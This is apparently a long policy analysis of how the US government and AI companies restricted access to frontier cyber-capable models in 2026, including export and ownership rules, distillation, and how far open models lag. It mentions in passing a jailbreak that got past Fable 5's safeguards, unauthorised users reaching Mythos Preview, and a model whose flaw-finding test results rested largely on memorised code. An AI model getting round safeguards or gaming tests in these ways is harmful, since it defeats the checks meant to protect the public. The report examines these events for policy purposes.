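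The complaint also comes from people who are not the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology and markets, called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" on the day of OpenAI's preview. It went further than Conner in arguing that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to satisfy it. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, described an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation before joining OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports, so his views and the Foundation's should not count as fully independent. He also now works for a company with a stake in the outcome.

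The threat explains OpenAI's behaviour less clearly than Conner suggests. A source quoted by Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. OpenAI might have accepted a limited preview anyway, to keep good relations with a large customer or because it shared some of the concern. But Altman wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news".

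No company is publicly known to have released a covered model without a review, which would be the best test of whether the scheme is voluntary in practice as well as on paper. But according to CNBC's sources, as Constantin relays them, officials have to approve the partners in both companies' cyber programmes. If that is right, the companies need permission to serve those customers, whatever the White House calls it. "Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of the system's effect on the largest companies, though not yet of its legal form.

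### Arguments about the pause

Even if the system amounts to licensing, there was a reasonable argument for stopping access first and investigating afterwards. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from hundreds of millions of people. Officials learned on short notice that someone had got past the safeguards, and could not be sure how much further the technique would go. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. A hosted model can be switched back on, whereas a successful attack on a hospital or power company is much harder to undo. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

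This argument supports a short pause better than it supports the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and competent testers could have checked that in a few days. The government could also have asked for a narrower measure, such as blocking all requests about software security until the tests were finished, which would have left most customers unaffected. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), published on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, adds that other leading developers are probably only months behind and open-source models less than a year, so a ban can at best delay the problem. A delay still has some value if defenders use it to repair their systems, but they had also lost access to the same models.

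Anthropic objected to how the government had intervened, but did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The Atlantic Council outlined what such a law might contain. Officials would publish the criteria for restricting a model and the way to appeal. Before suspending a model, they would have to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export office could enforce a restriction only on the basis of CAISI's written finding.

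The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted less than 30 days. The requirement for a written finding might have, because the government would have had to identify the harm, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison test. Companies have a reason to tell the government less about weaknesses in their products if a disclosure can lead to a shutdown. The Atlantic Council therefore wants review thresholds that do not depend on what companies volunteer. Anthropic will find it easier to keep its promise to report serious jailbreaks quickly if it can predict what officials will do with the reports.

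Altman thought a required preview period, in which experts look for a model's weaknesses, was "not a bad idea", but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a post on SmarterX's company blog. The two practices affect competition differently. If only testers have a model for a month, all other users wait equally long, so none gains on a competitor. If the government approves 20 customers, they get a better tool than their rivals, which is worth money to them. The same post quotes a warning that officials who know or control the timing could profit from it through insider trading. But a preview with no customers would leave hospitals and software companies unable to prepare before attackers got the model too. Published rules about which kinds of defender qualify for early access would keep most of the benefit of early preparation and leave officials less room for favouritism.

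### RUSI's three warnings

RUSI's commentary on the June events warned of fragmentation, exclusion and capture. It predates the framework, so later developments offer a partial check on those warnings.

It used "fragmentation" to mean that each company and government would set its own terms of access, with no shared criteria and no recourse for those left out. It compared the American order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets the European Commission's AI Office demand access to models, but under published powers. Events since then have mostly supported the warning. The US government cleared different customers for GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 in separate negotiations, and the framework that might have replaced those negotiations with common rules is secret.

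The warning that every country except the United States could be excluded proved right for Mythos 5, since American organisations regained access first. It proved wrong for Fable 5, the guarded model, because nearly everyone regained access at once. Foreign users had a weaker claim to the unguarded Mythos 5, even if they had previously passed Anthropic's checks.

Capture, which RUSI considers the most serious of the three, means that a government can shape what a company offers because the company bargains alone. A company is in a poor position to refuse when the Pentagon has just labelled it a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic in March. Companies may also welcome the relationship, since early government access can lead to contracts. The evidence is suggestive. Anthropic promised the government staff and computing power on the day it got its models back, and OpenAI changed its product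 during private talks. Both steps may have been sensible improvements. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for anything unrelated to security, so RUSI wants a common published standard that companies could cite when they refuse requests.

### What one episode can show

The shutdown showed that the US government can cut off customers around the world from a leading AI model within hours by sending a single letter, which had only been a theoretical prediction before June. It also confirmed that American providers can act as one supplier when their government wants them to, because within two weeks the two companies with the strongest new models were both releasing them to customers on lists that officials had approved. However, older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Chinese models remained available throughout, so users lost the newest tools but still had adequate ones for most work.

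One episode is a very poor guide to how often such cut-offs will happen. Even on the generous assumption that the years 2023 to 2026 were all alike, a cut-off in one of those four years gives a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly chance of about 0.6 to 81 per cent. The hypothetical company that spent $1 million a year on AI needed to know only whether the chance was above 5 or 15 per cent to decide whether to pay for a local alternative, and this interval is too wide to settle that. Customers who have moved since June are acting more on a judgement about American politics than on a measured risk.

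It is unclear whether the restrictions prevented any harm. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that the shutdown stopped, but an attack that never happened would leave no evidence. Learning more would require comparing similar models with and without restrictions, but the government restricted both of the leading new models that month.

The government's motive is uncertain. Steptoe reports that Ball could not tell whether the letter was aimed at Anthropic in particular or reflected an extreme concern for security. OpenAI also had to limit its release despite having no comparable feud with the government, which suggests a general concern, but only Anthropic received a legal order.

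The government's reasons for relenting are just as unclear. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic built a new classifier, showed that weaker models could match the Amazon result, promised closer cooperation and gained the support of much of the security profession. Any of these might have been decisive. The next company to receive such a letter will not know whether fixing the flaw is enough to get its model back.

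## Access divided by country

The June 2026 order distinguished between Americans and everyone else, and lasted less than three weeks. Providers had refused to serve some countries long before the order, and other national limits came afterwards. China and a few other states face the broadest limits. American allies can generally use public models as soon as Americans can, but their banks, cyber agencies and testers have had to wait for restricted models.

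### Country lists and ownership rules

OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API. It says customers who use the API, or offer it to others, outside these places risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Afghanistan, Chad and both Congos but omits Belarus, China and Cuba, so inclusion does not depend on a country's wealth or stability. Anthropic's *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) refers customers to a similar list, which includes the United Arab Emirates, according to the Emirati technology site tbreak.

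Lists like these sort customers by location, so a company can get round them by opening a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this loophole in September 2025 by barring organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries.

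A German software firm that was 60 per cent owned by a Beijing company could therefore use Claude before the change but not after it. It is less clear whether the firm could still use Claude if the stake were 40 per cent. The rule depends on control, and majority ownership is the only form of control that Anthropic spells out, but a smaller stake with special voting rights might also count.

Anthropic's rule was new in restricting Chinese-owned companies outside China. Anthropic and OpenAI already did not offer their products inside the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) is therefore too broad in calling the rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. The rule also covers companies under majority control from Russia, Iran or North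 Korea, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's main reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to hand over data or help intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad may be unable to resist even if its staff want to. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build tools for hostile armed forces or to train their own models on its outputs. Its last reason was that subsidiaries could use its models to compete with trusted technology companies from the United States and allied countries. This reason concerns market share at least as much as security.

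The ownership rule divides people by who owns their employer, while the June order divides them by nationality. Under the rule, a Chinese citizen who works for a British-owned company in London can use Claude. Under the order, neither that employee nor any British colleague could have used Fable 5. A provider can check ownership more easily than nationality because company registers and annual reports often record it, though ownership may be hard to trace through a chain of holding companies. However, the ownership rule means that people like the German firm's programmers would lose a tool because of who bought their employer.

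### Europe's wait for Mythos

European officials at first welcomed Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised the company in April 2026 for limiting the release while it worked out safeguards, according to Investor.bg's Bulgarian report *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic*. The same week, Anthropic's head for Britain, Ireland and northern Europe said some British financial institutions would get the model within days.

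Eurozone banks also expected to get access to Mythos. *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*, a Romanian report by Antena 3, quotes unnamed sources who thought this would take days or weeks. It also reports that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse of the model. Nagel's position is hard to reconcile with Lagarde's, because a restriction would have little effect if every bank in the world were exempt.

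The expected access had not come by 25 May, when The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still refusing it to European banks and regulators. The ECB supervises about 111 large banks, including local subsidiaries of Wall Street banks such as JPMorgan Chase, which had the model. Two banks in Frankfurt could thus have the same supervisor and face the same attackers, but have different tools to defend themselves, depending on where their parent companies were based.

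Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said the lack of access mattered even if others found the flaws and software companies fixed them, because attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. He said the new models could cut the time this takes from weeks to perhaps 30 minutes. A bank with Mythos can find and repair flaws in its own systems before anyone else knows about them, while a bank without it may first hear of a flaw when the patch comes out, and then has to install the patch before attackers can analyse it. Elderson called the lack of access "unfortunate" but no excuse for inaction, and hoped that the American banks would share what they had learned.

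Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June seemed to settle the matter. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* relays a Financial Times list of the countries that gained access:

- In Europe, they were France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland.
- Elsewhere, they were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India.

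The new members also included NATO, Swift, the securities depository Euroclear and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The list came from unnamed sources and so may be incomplete, but nearly every country on it is an American ally, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. Software flaws are just as dangerous to people in those regions who depend on the affected systems.

Ten days later the US order interrupted this access too. Philippe Baptiste, France's research minister, warned that an American "kill switch" threatened work in mathematics and the advanced sciences, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). When the order ended, only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

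The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic, and began testing it. The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) understates the delay, because American organisations were already replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to a set of them on 1 September, nine days before these reports appeared.

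### The British testers

Britain was in a better position than most of Europe because its AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. In June, the institute helped test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, according to Quartz. It did not get Mythos 5.1, and ITPro reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing.

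Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic did not explain the restriction to the institute. De Zoete stressed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point, the restriction could still have been an isolated decision by one company.

Later in September it began to look like American policy. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Mint, a senior American official said the government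 wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them.

The official presented this as established policy. Nobody disputes that the British institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, so the official's account can be right only if American testers had gone first each time. The companies could in principle have refused the request, but after June neither had much reason to annoy the White House over a foreign testing agency.

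On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the latest models before release, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Narayan had lobbied for the change, according to The Telegraph, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few governments could arrange such a meeting, and it is not a reliable way for any government to obtain access.

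Narayan named only one model the institute was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute's December tests of GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards are stronger evidence, at least for OpenAI, because an ordinary customer could not have run them. Narayan did not say whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

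Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Mythos abroad since October

Anthropic ended the American-only stage on 6 October, at least formally. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited security teams to apply for Mythos 5.1 and later models, which now include Mythos 5.2. The programme's rules state no condition about an applicant's country. Individuals can submit national identity cards, and testing firms can use CHECK, a British government accreditation, as proof of competence, which suggests that firms outside the United States can qualify.

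An applicant's country may still count against it. In October, Anthropic listed grounds for refusal that it later removed. Two of them, the local legal environment and the risk of being forced to share access, depend on the applicant's country as much as on the company itself. The US government also has a say in some approvals. A Brazilian power company can therefore apply for Mythos 5.2 but cannot know in advance whether its nationality will matter. The rules do not show how many foreign organisations Anthropic has approved.

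Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American government work, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Foreign government teams have to use the ordinary commercial services, though they can apply to the same verification programme, whose rules for government red teams do not mention nationality.

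### Legal powers and goodwill

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Office can demand access through an API or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. Each demand must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in court.

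The British institute has none of these powers, but its access has so far been more useful in one respect, because it sees many models before release, when a developer can still change them. The AI Office's power is meant mainly for models already on the European market. Because that power exists to enforce the law, it does not entitle a bank or a cyber agency to use the model for defence, and ENISA had to negotiate for that access.

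A provider can also avoid the AI Office's power to evaluate a model by not offering the model in the EU. The Act applies to models that companies offer there. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, there was arguably nothing on the European market for the AI Office to evaluate. European law can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't force a provider to sell one there. If European authorities demanded access to a model and an American order prohibited it, the provider would have to violate one of the two. Heavy demands could also encourage providers to release models in Europe last.

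The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets supervisors oversee important technology suppliers to the financial sector. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that European financial regulators signalled in early December that the law could apply to specialist AI companies as banks come to depend on them. Supervisors could then question an AI provider about its plans for a sudden loss of service, but they could not overrule an American order that caused one.

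### Rented computing power for Chinese companies

Chinese developers who cannot buy Claude can train their own models, but this takes large numbers of advanced chips, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. Until recently, developers could get around these limits by renting the restricted chips in another country and using them over the internet. *AI Export Controls*, an earlier paper from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, identified this as a gap in the rules, since the chips never enter China.

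A rule from the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, now covers part of the gap. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. It applies to certain data centres outside the United States that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries. Like Anthropic's ownership rule, it depends on the customer's corporate home, regardless of where the machines are.

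BIS published guidance on 1 December. Some operators that were already supplying such customers must get permission by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to keep doing so. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that already rents a large cluster to a Beijing developer might have to apply for US permission to continue. BIS will decide case by case, so the first decisions will show more clearly than the rule's text whether it is close to a ban, a formality or something in between.

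The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. People close to the industry expect some delays to new models.

The rule also matters to users in third countries. Chinese models are the main alternative for users who lose access to American ones, and anything that slows their development makes them a worse substitute. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, the United States gains power over its customers when their next-best option loses value, whether or not that was the rule's purpose.

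### Reports of Chinese limits

China may be considering restrictions of its own. A commentary in Business Standard summarised reports from the summer of 2026 that said the Chinese commerce ministry had called in large technology companies to discuss whether and how to limit exports of their best models. Reuters reported that officials also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Some months earlier, legal scholars had tried to outline a law under which the government could keep a frontier model within China or withhold it from the public.

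These reports describe discussions, not a rule. They are more plausible because Chinese authorities had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the start-up Manus and had told Moonshot to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. But a government can want to keep companies domestically owned and still be willing to let foreigners use their products.

Even a strict Chinese export ban would leave existing open-weight models in circulation and affect only future ones. A foreign company that keeps a Chinese model in case the United States cuts off access to American models would then have a backup that no longer improved. If both governments restricted access, each for its own reasons, the company could be left without a current model.

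### Whether to share with allies

The American official's argument for testing first has some merit. Each additional organisation with an unguarded model increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse it, and a government is responsible for its own hospitals and power grid before anyone else's. If a new model finds unknown flaws, giving only American defenders access for a few weeks could prevent serious damage.

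Britain answered that these risks "do not stop at national borders". The practical argument is that Americans and Europeans run much of the same software, so a flaw that either finds and reports gets fixed for both. British testers may also find weaknesses in a model's safeguards that American testers missed. Access also has direct uses. Narayan said that two British government pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, though some may prove harmless.

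*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, makes a broader case for working with allies. It argues that controls on chips alone will fail, because smugglers evade them and developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. It instead recommends three layers of control, so that someone who gets past one would still face the others: limits on the computing power available for training, limits on what and how much users may ask a model, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud.

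In a hypothetical system with three independent layers that each stop 70 per cent of attempts, only 2.7 per cent of attempts get past all three. But if one country enforces only one of the layers, people will go there, and 30 per cent of attempts will succeed. Chatham House wants allies to build the system together because the weakest participant largely determines the result.

A shared system of controls requires allies to trust Washington. In April, Chatham House already considered American policy too erratic for allies to entrust their security to systems they did not control, and it advised them to diversify. That advice is in some tension with its recommendation of shared controls, because every independent supplier an ally builds up is another that must apply them. The events of June and September strengthened the case for diversifying and made the shared system harder to build.

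Mark Jamison, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would restrict far less. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) accepts limits on adversaries and on clearly military capabilities. But Jamison argues that ordinary foreign customers, if blocked, would turn to competitors, and that these alternatives would remain after the restrictions ended, as they did with satellite navigation. Jamison also argues that wide use improves a model, because it brings the developer data and feedback and encourages others to write software for it.

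The argument about lost customers is the stronger of the two because network effects among AI users are weak. Jamison says little about how to handle a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Access tiers are one way to pursue wide adoption without ignoring misuse.

Another difficulty is that Jamison wants American AI to become so essential "that the world cannot live without it". To a French minister worried about a kill switch, that dependence is the danger. A commitment to limit future cut-offs could make it easier to accept, but Jamison proposes none.

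While Congress was considering wider export controls, the American Action Forum suggested a compromise in which the government would restrict access to the underlying models but let companies export applications built on them. The Forum was also concerned about universities, whose foreign students come under the deemed-export rule. In 2021, 83 per cent of the doctorates earned by international students in the United States were in science and engineering. Restrictions based on nationality would therefore apply inside American laboratories as well as abroad.

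Some of those excluded suspect that the real aim is commercial. ITPro reported that British officials had told the Financial Times that the loss of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The institute is a poor example of such a shift, because it sells nothing that competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic gave up potential foreign sales for as long as it kept the model in the United States. The banks provide a stronger example, since JPMorgan could search for flaws with a tool that its European competitors could not get. But Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members before the US government had any formal part in releases, and may simply have started with the companies it knew.

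The Business Standard commentary argues that most trade restrictions that governments have justified by security in recent years were really protectionism, but that it is too soon to assume the same here. It cites the reports from Beijing as a sign that China's security fears are genuine, because China had been using cheap models to extend its economic influence and limiting their export would undermine that effort.

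A government can also put its own country first for security rather than commercial reasons. It may secure American systems before allies receive a model, but to a German bank this looks much like protectionism and does the same harm while the bank waits. Approval figures by country would help distinguish the two motives. Protectionism would be hard to avoid as an explanation if foreign organisations with good security waited much longer than American ones for Mythos 5.2, even after American systems had been patched. That explanation would lose most of its support if the waits were about the same.

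### The position in early December 2026

| Countries | Public models, such as Fable 5.2 | Restricted models, such as Mythos 5.2 | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Available | Open to vetted applicants; separate government cloud since 30 November | Provider's vetting; government involvement in some approvals |
| United Kingdom | Available | Open to vetted applicants since 6 October | As above; testing before release rests on voluntary agreements, reaffirmed 12 October |
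| European Union | Available | ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September; open to vetted applicants since 6 October | As above; the AI Office has a legal power to evaluate models on the EU market |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland | Available | Some organisations reported in Glasswing from 2 June until the order of 12 June; open to vetted applicants since 6 October | Provider's vetting and American policy |
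| Other supported countries, such as the United Arab Emirates | Available | No published bar since 6 October; approvals unknown | Provider's vetting and American policy |
| China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Not offered by Anthropic, including to majority-owned companies abroad since September 2025 | Not offered | For Chinese companies, large-scale rented computing abroad restricted since 19 November; some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 |

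## Measurements of leakage, catch-up and the defenders' head start

A provider or government that restricts a model hopes to keep a dangerous capability from attackers long enough for defenders to repair their systems. The restriction fails if outsiders gain access to the model, if models that anyone can download soon match it, or if defenders leave the flaws unrepaired. Some evidence now exists on each of these failures, though much of it comes from companies with a stake in the answer.

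### Unauthorised users

People outside the approved organisations gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes them as a small group. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. Anthropic opened an investigation and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

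Nobody has reported any harm from this, but whether harm occurred depended on what the intruders chose to do. They had access to a hosted service, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such intrusions happen, and any count would miss intruders who kept quiet.

Leaks should become more likely as a programme admits more defenders, even if all of them are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that each member organisation had an independent 1 in 100 chance of leaking access in any month. A programme with 50 members would then have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak that month, and one with 200 members about 87 per cent.

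### Copying through distillation

Distillation extracts far more from closed models, but it produces only an imitation of them. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (Reuters, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times). According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on AI risk, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone.

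Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits original changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese developers also deny that they advanced by distilling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. If that is true, better safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI moved some of the copying to Google and Meta, though Moonshot's denial could still be accurate for Kimi K3.

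The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much capability leaked. Anthropic decides which accounts look suspicious, so the count may include some heavy business customers and miss careful copiers. An exchange can contain a one-line answer or a long program, and only the developer that trained on the exchanges knows how much they improved its model.

Copying on this scale is cheap, however. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* gives the model's launch price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 200 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $10 million.

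Researchers have estimated how much distillation helps China by comparing its progress with its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, they would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone, but the actual gap is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as quadrupling China's chips.

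These figures are consistent with each other. The United States has about 16 times China's computing power. If the lag is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, quadrupling China's chips would cut the ratio from 16 to 4 and halve the lag. But the figures may agree only because they rest on similar assumptions. Some of the estimated effect of distillation could also come from talented engineers and more efficient training methods.

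### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the catch-up lag is to take a new open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the months between them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to reach that score. Defenders need to know how soon open models will match the current frontier, and the method only measures how long it took them to match an older one.

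Estimates also cover different abilities. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in the summer. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open models in general, and projects that the gap could grow to nine.

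| Estimate | Lag | What it measures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October | 6–7 months | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 against earlier closed models on an index of cyber tests | Most of the tests concern writing exploits, which is only part of an attack |
| AISI, summer | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks and simulated attacks | Open models had not yet tried to match the jump made by Mythos Preview |
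| Mozilla, September | 3–6 months | General ability | Good average scores can hide weakness on hard tasks |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Up to 9 months | A projection for Chinese models | It assumes that limits on copying and chips keep working |

Mozilla's announcement of its *State of Open Source AI* report puts the gap in performance at just 3 per cent. But UC Today's *Mozilla Report* cites a demanding test of long computer tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model 67.9. An average that includes many easy tasks makes models look alike because nearly all models pass those tasks. The gap on demanding tasks matters for security because breaking into a well-defended network is long and difficult.

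AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also ran a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

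Other testers reached similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, from February, but its general abilities to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles over the same period, so on its figures open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones.

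None of these tests included an open model that could rival Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, allows a more direct check. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance, so on this test a downloadable model matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

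Memorised code could make the match look closer than it is. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a separate test by the security company Irregular, which hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The same memory would help an attacker find flaws in widely used open-source software, but would help much less with a company's private code. Irregular had seen the behaviour in closed models too, so memorisation does not necessarily favour either open-weight or closed models.

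The Artificial Analysis scores are a rough check on the general estimates. In June the best closed model led GLM-5.2 by 9 points. In late 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, doubling the lead to 18 points. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests. The lead also tends to be largest just after a closed release, and Fable 5.2 was only weeks old. Converting 18 points into months would require knowing when a closed model first scored 47 on the revised index. The scores suggest that open models have lost ground since June, which makes the low end of Mozilla's range look out of date, but they can't confirm a nine-month lead.

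Estimates of how the lag is changing are even less reliable than estimates of its size. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through one set of scores and jokingly predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December 2026. It then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the lag averaged just under five months and was growing on most of them. The predicted date has passed with closed models well ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks may understate the lag in everyday use.

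The weaker models are cheaper to run, however, so an attacker using one can afford many more attempts. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

If copying models and getting computing power both become harder for Chinese developers, their lag should grow. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on a smaller existing model.

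Moonshot relies heavily on data centres abroad. If it loses access to them completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, which could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. The company has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Safeguards against distillation have also slowed it.

If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average, compared with six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The longer interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, raising it from six months to the projected nine, even if each model were as close to the frontier as before. But users can switch to whichever open model is best, so the overall lag would grow by less if another developer released a competitive open model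 between Moonshot's releases.

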